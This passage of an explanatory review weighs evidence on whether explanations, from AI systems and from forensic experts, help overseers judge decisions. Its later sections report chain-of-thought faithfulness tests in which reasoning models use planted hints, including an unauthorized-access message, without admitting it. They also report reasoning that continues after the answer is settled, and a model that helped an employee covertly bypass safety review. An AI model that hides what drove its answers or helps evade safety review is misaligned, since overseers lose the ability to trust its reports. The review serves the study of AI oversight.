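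Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, adds that the researchers counted errors against the verdicts of four experts. With rationales, screeners wrongly accepted fewer proposals and wrongly rejected substantially more. Neither Okoone nor Wright gives the error rates, so readers can't calculate how well each group told good proposals from bad ones, but the pattern looks like a greater willingness to reject. In several earlier experiments, explanations made lay people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Here they made screeners reject more proposals, because GPT-4 had recommended rejecting 28 of the 48, so in both cases people moved towards the AI's advice.

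How much harm this does depends on whether anyone reviews the decision later. At MIT Solve, another set of judges can still turn down a wrongly accepted proposal, but a wrongly rejected one is normally not reviewed again.

### Choosing between defensible methods

Competent people disagree about some choices in professional work, so the AI's advice on them may not be wrong. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether a training scheme raised wages might compare trainees with similar people who did not attend, or compare the trainees' wages before and after the scheme. An AI agent may favour one method and give good reasons for it, and the analyst may accept its advice.

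The analyst in this example deferred to the agent but made no mistake, and may have saved some effort. The deference would matter more if the methods gave different results, because whoever set the agent's lean toward one method could then influence the findings even if everyone's choices were defensible.

The analyst might justify the method with the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent. A reader would then have little chance of learning where the justification came from, because an analyst who chose the same method unaided would probably give some of the same standard arguments.

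That is a problem for organisations that put a human expert between the AI and the final decision. A manager who sees that the AI and the expert agree, and that the expert gives good reasons, will naturally count this as two pieces of evidence. Suppose the manager starts at even odds, the AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, and so does the expert's. If the two reached their answers independently, the ratios multiply to 16, and justified confidence is 94%. If the expert has only repeated the AI's case, the ratio stays at 4 and justified confidence at 80%. The expert's written reasons would look much the same either way. (Even without an AI in the room, experts may not know how they reached a decision, a difficulty that researchers have studied in forensic examiners.)

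### Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease

In medicine, researchers can test reviewers with years of training on cases with known answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 lay people. Each participant judged 12 skin photographs with advice from an image-recognition model. One group saw only the model's prediction and its stated confidence. The others also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a different model.

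The written explanations swayed lay people most. When the AI was wrong, those who read them lost 21.1 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 14.6 for those who saw only the prediction. Physicians lost almost no accuracy with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

The physicians' low accuracy without AI makes that conclusion much weaker than it sounds. The lay people only had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, but the physicians had to name the disease from a photograph, with no history or examination. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. About 38 physicians used each format, and each saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong. If their unaided accuracy on those images was typical, each group had only about 11 correct answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones. A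 physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have lost no accuracy. Measuring resistance would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, which can't be determined from accuracy.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in difficulty. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", which the paper defines as giving right answers only when the AI was right. But this definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Given two images on which the AI was wrong, a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong. With three images, the chance of getting all of them wrong would be 69%. The students may have followed the AI more, or they may just have known less dermatology.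 The same flaw affects the finding that deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with.

Written explanations did not make the physicians significantly more accurate than the bare prediction did. Their first diagnoses improved by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with the written explanation, a gap that is not statistically significant. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with written explanations. The correlation between the two was 0.49 for physicians who read them and 0.08 for physicians without AI. For lay people, the explanations worsened this match when the AI was wrong. This contrast is the best sign in the study that training changes what a reader gets from an explanation,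 but it rests on little data, since a correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of .010 implies about 26 data points.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, where the study's lead author works, is more cautious than the preprint. It reports that the effect of a persuasive explanation falls sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

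### Explanations that point to something in the image

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues compared how well dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI that explained its diagnoses and with a standard AI that did not. The explanations raised the dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas correctly identified and the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared, so a doctor can't raise it just by calling everything melanoma.

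This is the right comparison for judging an explanation, because dermatologists had AI advice for both groups of decisions. But the gain is small, and the overall figure combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the explanations may only have made dermatologists agree more often with a more accurate AI. The eye-tracking is some evidence that the explanations did more. Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they went back to the image to look for the reason.

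*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on head CT scans without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. This comparison shows that correct advice with annotations helps, but not how much the annotations contributed.

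The clinicians in that trial lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right on 80% of scans, which left more right advice to reject. Out of 50 scans with advice, a reader who rejects a tenth of the 40 right answers makes four mistakes, as does a reader who accepts two-fifths of the 10 wrong ones. A good explanation should therefore help overseers accept right answers as well as catch wrong ones.

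Annotations on a scan show a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can then judge whether there is blood there. Expertise ought to help most in this situation. Not all visual explanations help, however. Xu and colleagues found that heatmaps did no better than a prediction alone for the primary care physicians, who may not have known how to interpret the highlighted skin.

An explanation can also be unreliable evidence even when the feature it cites is really there. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI mistook an atypical but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person can look at the photograph and more or less agree, but doesn't know how often harmless moles are lopsided too. In the terms used earlier, the explanation named a feature but left out its likelihood ratio. A dermatologist who has seen thousands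 of moles has a rough idea of that ratio, and can accept the description while rejecting the diagnosis. The loan officer can do the same with a paragraph about late payments, after seeing enough borrowers who paid late but went on to repay their loans.

Questioning the AI may not be a good substitute for this kind of knowledge. The D^3 Institute at Harvard points to research on professionals who tried to validate a model's output and got more arguments for accepting it.

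### Judging before seeing the advice

Several of MIT Solve's screeners told Lane and colleagues that they would have liked to form their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. Many proposals for better oversight include this step, which gives reviewers an answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. Half their participants diagnosed each image, saw the advice and then decided again. The other half saw the advice from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was practically the same in both orders, for physicians (p = .572) and for lay people (p = .650). However, more participants in the advice-first group were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who read written explanations, the increase was 19 percentage points, but with around 19 physicians in each group,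 that is three or four people. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but it is suggestive at best because the measure also picks up lack of skill.

The stronger argument for judging first is that it preserves evidence. If a physician writes down a diagnosis and the AI then gives the same one, the agreement is some evidence that the diagnosis is right, because neither could have copied the other. If they differ, there is a record of who changed their mind and whether the change was for the better. If the analyst in the wage example noted a preferred method before seeing the agent's, a reader of the justification could tell whether the choice was the analyst's own. Judging first takes extra time on every case and helps only if the reviewer's unaided judgment is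 worth having. It could add a lot for a radiologist looking at a head scan, but it adds little for physicians who are right 11.5% of the time from a photograph.

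## Mock-jury experiments on what makes a forensic expert convincing

Jurors are less able to judge an expert's explanation than most of the professionals above. Few have ever compared two fingerprints, and they seldom learn after the trial whether the examiner who explained the match was right. Psychologists have studied what makes an expert convincing to jurors, mostly with mock juries.

*Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2015) describes a jury simulation as an experiment that tries to mirror the basic features of a jury's decision. Participants read or watch a shortened trial, rate the expert and the evidence, and give a verdict. Researchers vary some feature of the testimony, such as the expert's experience, and keep the rest of the case the same. They assign participants to versions at random, so if the groups' responses differ by more than chance would explain, they can attribute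 the difference to that feature.

An invented case usually has no right verdict, so researchers can't count errors as they could in the AI experiments. But they can roughly measure how well jurors tell strong evidence from weak by varying the quality of the expert's evidence and checking whether jurors respond.

### Experience against scientific testing

In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues (2016) varied three features of a forensic examiner's testimony: whether anyone had scientifically tested the method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. Online participants read a summary, about 700 words long, of either a sexual assault case with a bite mark or an attempted murder case with a fingerprint. For a second experiment, the researchers expanded the fingerprint case to about 7,500 words and filmed it in eight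 versions, one for each combination of the three features. Actual jurors and people eligible for jury duty watched one version and deliberated in groups.

The examiner's experience had a strong effect in both experiments. Online, it affected how strong participants found the evidence and how they judged guilt. Participants who watched the filmed trial also gave an experienced examiner's evidence more weight. The technology made no difference. Online participants rated evidence from a scientifically tested method as stronger, but testing did not affect their judgments of guilt, and it had no effect in the filmed trial.

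These are poor priorities for judging whether the match is right. In extracts that Palo Alto University reprinted in *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, Koehler and colleagues point out that experience and credentials predict accuracy poorly in research on expertise, and that forensic science seems to be no exception. If so, an examiner's long career has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and jurors who rely on it gain felt confidence with little or no justified confidence.

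Koehler and colleagues suggest that people may already consider fingerprint comparison reliable when a skilled examiner does it. If so, hearing that the method had been tested would add little, while the examiner's experience would indicate skill. The length of the trial may also have mattered, since a statement about testing is easier to overlook in 7,500 words than in 700. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* describes an earlier experiment in which Smith and colleagues found that people could tell weak evidence from strong when they saw it by itself, but less well when it was part of a case.

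To test the effect of experience, the researchers compared an examiner who seemed very experienced with one who seemed very inexperienced. The two differed in training, number of cases and courtroom appearances all at once, so the experiments can't show which of these persuaded people, or how much of it an examiner would need.

It is also unclear whether experience changed any verdicts in the filmed trial. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018), a US National Institute of Justice article, summarises three filmed experiments by Schweitzer. The first closely resembles the one in the 2016 paper and may be the same. Martin and Moore report that experience influenced jurors more than scientific validation did, but did not seem to affect the jury's verdict.

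### Satisfying explanations

*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) examined the expert's explanation as well as the expert. Across three online studies, 1,853 people read about a murder case adapted from the real trial of a highway patrol officer. They read summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, then a transcript of a DNA expert's testimony. The expert explained how the laboratory had analysed touch DNA, the traces that people leave when they handle things, and concluded that the DNA on the victim's car door came from the officer.

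Participants gave a verdict, then rated the expert's expertise and said how satisfying they found the explanation, from 1 to 7. In all three studies, participants who were more satisfied with the explanation rated the expert's expertise higher and convicted more often. With each extra point of satisfaction, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.88 times as high in the first study, 1.53 times in the second and 1.44 times in the third. For someone with a 50% chance of convicting, the first figure would mean a rise to 65%. Gittings and colleagues describe it as making people almost twice as likely to vote guilty, which treats odds as probabilities.

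These correlations don't show that a satisfying explanation causes convictions. Participants who were already persuaded by the other evidence might have found the DNA testimony more satisfying because it agreed with them. This is a serious possibility because they gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation.

The third study tested cause and effect more directly. Half of its 738 participants read the original testimony. The rest read a version in which the expert reached the same conclusion on the same basis, but spoke casually, sounded less confident, was less clear and said "like" throughout. The two versions were 856 and 847 words long.

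The original wording raised satisfaction from 5.67 to 6.06 and perceived expertise by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. It had no significant overall effect on verdicts, so the experiment did not show that fluent, confident delivery makes jurors more likely to convict.

Gittings and colleagues do report an indirect effect through perceived expertise. They multiplied the rise in perceived expertise (0.35 points) by the increase in the log-odds of a guilty vote associated with each point (0.32). The product, 0.11, would raise a juror's chance of convicting from 50% to about 53%. Only the 0.35 comes from random assignment. The 0.32 is another correlation between verdicts and ratings that people gave afterwards, so it has the same weakness as the satisfaction results.

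The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence too. With 738 people, the difference in conviction rates between the two halves has a standard error of up to 3.7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a three-point effect. The manipulation was also mild. Even people who read the worse version were fairly satisfied, so a really muddled expert might lose more votes.

In all three studies, participants rated an expert with a PhD as having more general expertise than one with a bachelor's degree, but they did not convict more often. In the second study, participants also found the same explanation more satisfying from a man with a PhD than from a man with a bachelor's degree, but this result did not recur in the third. Koehler and colleagues may have found stronger effects of experience because they changed many aspects of the examiner's background at once.

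The expert in these studies always reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. The results therefore can't show whether satisfying explanations accompany right conclusions more often than wrong ones, which Palod and colleagues' experiment could show for AI explanations.

### Photographs and ease of processing

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a sign that the information is true. For example, a photograph of a fingerprint beside a claim about how long fingerprints last would help a reader picture the subject without giving evidence for the claim.

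In *Court Case Context and Fluency-Promoting Photos Inflate the Credibility of Forensic Science*, Sanson, Crozier and Strange (2020) asked people to judge whether claims about forensic science were true or false. Some claims came with a related photo that had no value as evidence. The Duke Center for Science and Justice summarises the results in *Justice System Must Improve Quality of Forensic Science for Courtroom Presentation*. Photos made people more inclined to judge claims true, and so did attributing the claims to an expert in court. A second experiment varied the courtroom setting and the source's expertise separately, and each made people more inclined to answer "true". In the AI experiments, c measured this general inclination.

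In *Truthiness and law*, Derksen, Giroux and colleagues (2020) found a similar bias when people read short accounts of a witness who saw an offence. Readers rated the witness as more credible when a related but uninformative photo came with the account. Uninformative text had no significant effect, unlike in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment with language models as readers.

The researchers varied the photos and attributed the effect to fluency, but a photo might also make a claim look better documented. If fluency is the right explanation, it also applies to written rationales, because language models write readable prose for both right and wrong answers.

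### Likeable and dislikeable experts

Earlier experiments had found that mock jurors considered a likeable expert more credible than a cold or arrogant one. Younan and Martire (2021) pointed out in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* that in some of these experiments, the likeable experts were also more willing to admit uncertainty. That is a mark of good testimony, so the jurors might have been responding to the quality of the opinion. The case materials were also thin, which may have given likeability more influence than it would have in a fuller trial.

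Their own two studies, with 456 people in total, varied likeability and quality separately. Participants chose between life in prison and a death sentence for a convicted murderer after an expert testified that the man would probably be violent again. In the strong version, the expert was a psychologist with a doctorate, 14 years of relevant experience and a measured accuracy of 90–94%, who had interviewed the man for 15 hours. In the weak version, the expert was a psychotherapist with two years in private practice who had interviewed him for half an hour and whose accuracy nobody had tested.

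The likeable expert was modest and friendly, while the dislikeable one was condescending and complained about repetitive questions. The first study presented both versions as transcripts. The second showed them on video and added a transcript without cues that the expert was likeable or dislikeable. Participants rated the expert's credibility and the value and weight of the testimony, and the table gives the average on a scale from 0 to 100.

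| Expert's manner | Strong testimony | Weak testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable, first study | 84.5 | 62.7 |
| Dislikeable, first study | 72.8 | 47.9 |
| Likeable, second study | 80.6 | 66.9 |
| Neutral, second study | 83.5 | 62.8 |
| Dislikeable, second study | 69.1 | 53.2 |

The quality of the testimony affected scores more than the expert's manner did. But an unpleasant manner lowered the expert's score about as much when the testimony was strong as when it was weak. In the second study, a dislikeable expert with strong testimony scored only about two points higher than a likeable one with weak testimony.

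The likeable version did no better than the neutral one, which suggests that people assume an expert is pleasant until they see otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because one version was on video and the other was in text. If the result holds, a chatbot that explained itself politely every time would avoid the penalty for arrogance, even if its answers were bad.

The contrast with Koehler and colleagues is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that these participants cared about measured accuracy. The strong expert was better in every respect, including training and experience, so a participant who ignored the accuracy figures and looked only at the psychologist's career would have given similar ratings.

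Younan and Martire report that neither the quality of the testimony nor the expert's likeability affected the sentence, but their first study is less clear about quality. Counts recovered from the percentages show that 44 of 112 people chose death after strong testimony (39%), compared with 26 of 106 after weak testimony (25%). Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Their analysis did not detect this difference because its estimate for quality covered only people who had read the likeable expert. In the second study, however, the gap disappeared, with 32 of 120 choosing death after strong testimony and 31 of 118 after weak testimony, so the earlier result may have been a fluke.

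### What cross-examination changes

Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, tested how jurors at a county courthouse respond when an opposing lawyer questions how an expert reached a conclusion. In their hypothetical case, a forensic dentist testified for the prosecution about a bite mark. They varied whether the defence lawyer asked about the subjectivity of the comparison, and whether the lawyer asked about the dentist's exposure to information that could bias the comparison without helping it, such as a suspect's criminal record. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, an unofficial summary, the 225 jurors read a transcript and did not deliberate.

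Jurors found the dentist less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted either that the comparison rested on subjective judgment or that he had seen potentially biasing information. But the results suggest that experts can protect themselves from such challenges by working in a laboratory that keeps this information from them.

Jurors therefore did consider validity once a lawyer had raised it. The protection that blinding gave the dentist is especially good evidence of this, because if the questions had only made jurors suspicious of experts, what the dentist knew should have mattered little. A match made without knowledge of the suspect's record is better evidence, since the dentist can't simply be repeating what the police already believed. But blinding doesn't show that the method works, and jurors may still give too much weight to a blinded expert who uses a bad method.

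In the experiments reported in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) found that cross-examining a firearms examiner changed neither jurors' perceptions nor their individual verdicts. Firearms examiners have traditionally testified that a gun leaves unique marks on bullets and casings. In a webinar, *Mock Juror Perceptions of Forensics*, Garrett and colleagues explained that examiners had toned down their conclusions after scientific criticism, a Justice Department policy and rulings by judges. The experiments also tested more cautious wordings of the examiner's conclusion, and only the most limited, that the examiner "cannot exclude the defendant's gun", reduced guilty verdicts.

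Jurors' earlier beliefs about a method might explain why cross-examination worked for bite marks but not for firearms. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, reported by Martin and Moore, the expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. This led jurors to value bite-mark evidence less but to find fingerprint analysis more credible. Schweitzer suggested that jurors may have trusted fingerprints more to begin with, in which case admitting the possibility of error might have made the expert sound honest. If this is right, challenges will work worst against methods that people already trust too much. The bite-mark result is hard to reconcile with the claim in Schweitzer's project summary that jurors were apparently insensitive to evidence of errors.

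A record of the examiner's own mistakes had a more consistent effect. *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence*, from the US forensic statistics research centre CSAFE, describes two experiments by Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, with 1,398 and 1,420 participants. Depending on the version, the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year's blind proficiency tests, had made six, claimed to be highly proficient without proof, or did not mention proficiency. In both experiments, six mistakes led to fewer convictions than the other versions did. Even so, 65% of participants convicted in the first experiment and 71% in the second.

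Participants in the first experiment were no more likely to convict when told the expert had a perfect record than when told nothing about the expert's mistakes, but those in the second experiment were. Participants who heard nothing about mistakes may have assumed there were few. Overseers who see an AI system's explanation without an error rate could make the same assumption. CSAFE warns that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only good scores.

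CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) summarises an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett, with 1,716 participants, which found that a rebuttal expert called by the defence can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. This doesn't necessarily improve jurors' judgment. If the match is good evidence, jurors who disregard it after a rebuttal have gone from giving it too much weight to giving it too little. To show that rebuttal improves judgment, researchers would need to test it against strong and weak fingerprint evidence and find that it reduces the weight jurors give to the weak evidence more.

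Jurors in real trials may get less information than these experiments provided. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined reports and testimony from several forensic fields in an Australian case. The material often left out or glossed over how well the experts performed and whether other experts agreed with them, though it could still look complete. Judges can give jurors instructions or training videos about such gaps, but lawyers need access to an examiner's error record before they can use it in cross-examination.

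### From ratings to verdicts

Several of these experiments changed ratings without clearly changing verdicts. One reason is that a verdict has only two values, while a rating can show a small change. If a juror would convict only when at least 90% sure of guilt, testimony that raises the juror's confidence from 60% to 75% would change the rating but not the verdict. In Koehler and colleagues' online experiment, most participants acquitted in every version of both cases.

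A jury also has to decide more than whether the expert is right. A juror can fully accept a fingerprint match and still acquit, because the suspect may have left the print on some other occasion. An overseer, by contrast, usually decides whether to accept the answer that the explanation supports. A persuasive explanation could therefore affect an overseer's decision more than persuasive expert testimony affects a verdict.

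Real jurors might pay more attention to the expert's method than mock jurors do, because their verdicts can send someone to prison and they sit through a trial instead of reading a short transcript online. But in the more realistic of Koehler and colleagues' experiments, which used a filmed trial, people ignored scientific testing and still gave weight to experience, so more realism doesn't necessarily make people pay more attention to validity.

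The lack of deliberation in many of these experiments could matter more. In the filmed trial, discussion had little effect on most people's views, but nearly one in five changed their verdict, almost always from guilty to not guilty. Martin and Moore report that in another of Schweitzer's experiments, evidence in the defendant's favour did not sway jurors at first, but after deliberation it influenced them as much as the examiner's experience did. A loan officer who reviews refusals alone has no colleague who might bring up a neglected point.

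## Tests of whether a model's explanation matches what drives its answers

A defence lawyer can ask a forensic examiner how a comparison was done and what else the examiner knew about the suspect. If a loan officer suspects that a model refused an applicant because of the postcode, asking the model will only produce another explanation that may not match what drove the decision.

Reading a model's explanation closely won't show whether its steps produced the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) had models write step-by-step solutions under two prompts. One asked only for a solution. The other gave the model the answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning that leads to this answer". Both prompts can produce a sound, readable solution, but a model that already has the answer doesn't need the steps to reach it.

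There is also no list of the model's real reasons to compare the explanation with. Developers can inspect every number inside a model, but they usually can't tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They change the question or the reasoning, then check whether the answer changes in the way the explanation would lead a reader to expect. (People's accounts of their own judgments pose a similar problem.)

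### Planting a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added a hint to a question, checked whether the model used it, and if so, looked for any mention of the hint in the model's reasoning trace. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen option A. Others suggested misconduct, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer.

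Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized-access message, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. On average, traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident, so readers might well have trusted the unfaithful traces more.

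A trace that doesn't mention a hint is only weak evidence that Claude ignored the hint. Suppose Claude never mentions a hint that it hasn't used. Its trace would then omit the hint 100% of the time when Claude ignored it and 75% of the time when Claude used it, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 in favour of Claude having ignored it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version of the test, which uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer and count the cases where the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer. Wrong hints make it easier to attribute the switch to the hint, and open-ended questions make it less likely that the model reached the hinted answer by chance.

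The score measures how often a model acknowledges a hint that changed its answer, so an overseer also needs to know how often hints change its answers. Suppose a model switches to the hinted wrong answer on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on five of them. It scores 25% and gives 15 wrong answers for a reason it didn't disclose. A second model that switches on four questions and never acknowledges the hint scores 0%, but gives only four such answers.

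The 2025 figures are mainly of historical interest because both models are obsolete. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs with a hint. In those 10,276 runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. On the same assumption as before, the absence of any mention of a hint has a likelihood ratio of about 10 for the DeepSeek model, which makes it fairly good evidence that the model did not use one. The ratio for the ByteDance model is only 1.7.

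Young found that models acknowledged hints least often when the hint appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or when the user suggested an answer (53.9%). Young had expected them to be least open about hints in the question's metadata and hints that exposed the grading code. The result of a hint test therefore depends on the type of hint, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that it also depends on where the hint appears.

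A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress any mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of what is in the trace. Either way, an overseer who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

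Researchers disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint in a reasoning trace. Three ways of scoring Young's 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, agreement between scoring methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The choice of judge model may also have affected the 2025 figure for R1, since Claude 3 Opus finds far fewer acknowledgements in R1's traces than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 does.

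Hint tests also work only if hints can mislead the model. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness, partly because newer models had largely stopped using such hints. That was premature, because newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, and so do 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints fairly often and rarely mention them. But all these companies now release only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention a hint that the summary omits.

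### Predicting the next answer

If the loan model really refused the applicant because of heavy debts, a similar applicant with light debts should have a better chance of approval. A reader who knows the model's real reasons should therefore be able to predict its decisions on similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

In the study, 18 models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and explained their answers. Five other AI models, acting as observers, then predicted each model's answer to a related question, once without its explanation of the original answer and once with it. The related questions came from the same data and usually differed from the original in one or two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. There were 7,000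 pairs of questions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts the loan model's decisions on 100 similar applications and gets 70 right without the explanations and 80 right with them. The score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

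An average like this can hide cases where explanations made the observer's predictions worse. The explanations might have corrected 10 wrong predictions and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 16 and spoiled 6. Both give 33%, but in the second case the observer would not know which explanations to distrust.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Results were similar when observers read reasoning traces instead. No explanation could have raised the scores to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while observers given explanations scored 35.6%.

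Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened for 12.9% and 15.1% of pairs with the two smallest models they compared, and for 5.8% to 8.8% with the others, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Observers might have made some of those wrong predictions without the explanation too.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The principle is respectable and easy to understand, but it can't have decided both cases.

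Average scores ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that explanations mislead mainly because models describe poorly how they use the most relevant facts, not because they conceal social bias. That may be right for income, but a bank worried about a particular bias would still need to test for it.

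Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Predictions were better with the model's own explanation in all five model families, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the difference was small. It was largest for GPT-5 models, where the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the five families, the score with another model's explanations was between 88% and 95% of the score with the model's own.

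This makes it harder to treat the score as a measure of faithfulness. If two models weigh the same facts, one can describe the other's reasons accurately without access to them. Most of the score may therefore come from reasons that many models share. An explanation based on these shared reasons can help an overseer predict ordinary decisions, but it will probably leave out whatever is peculiar to the model, including any faults.

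### Causes that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts. An AI agent read 30 responses to each prompt, picked out an unexpected behaviour, and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see which ones changed that behaviour.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function with two parameters named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, which doesn't change what the function does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names had apparently misled the model. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review because of a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

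The agent also wrote an explanation of each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found these explanations often compelling but expected many of them to be partly wrong, so they judged everything by the measured effects of the edits. They counted an edit as a cause if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if the change was no more than 15 points.

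They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI predict these effects. Three such tools had helped in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to hide some behaviour. None helped here, so the experiment was still necessary. One of the tools describes internal activity in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but described the detail as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

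Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that alter a model's input, because models give varying answers to identical prompts and can react to trivial changes such as a missing comma. A changed answer may therefore be unrelated to the reason the researchers removed from the input. Repeating each prompt 30 times deals with variation between runs, and the 50-point threshold rules out small effects. Neither step excludes edits that change several things at once, so Karvonen and colleagues used AI judges to remove those cases. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that an altered input can be so unnatural that the model behaves unusually. Mayne and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using real records.

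### Changing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also keep the question the same and alter the reasoning trace, either by cutting it short and asking for an answer or by deleting some of the steps. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the rest of the solution builds on them. As its title indicates, the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is.

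*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An overseer would see careful deliberation that no longer affected the decision. The stated reasons might still be accurate, if they were what led the model to its answer. A model may also need every step of its written reasoning and still leave out the hint that made it favour one option from the start. Tests that insert errors into the reasoning have a further weakness, because a model that notices and corrects a mistake will give the same answer as a model that ignored the reasoning entirely.

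### Why the tests disagree

Disagreements like these also occur with much simpler explanations. Shanklin and colleagues compared measures for explanations that highlight certain inputs as important, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much support the decision loses when the model receives only the highlighted inputs, and comprehensiveness measures the loss when the model receives everything except them.

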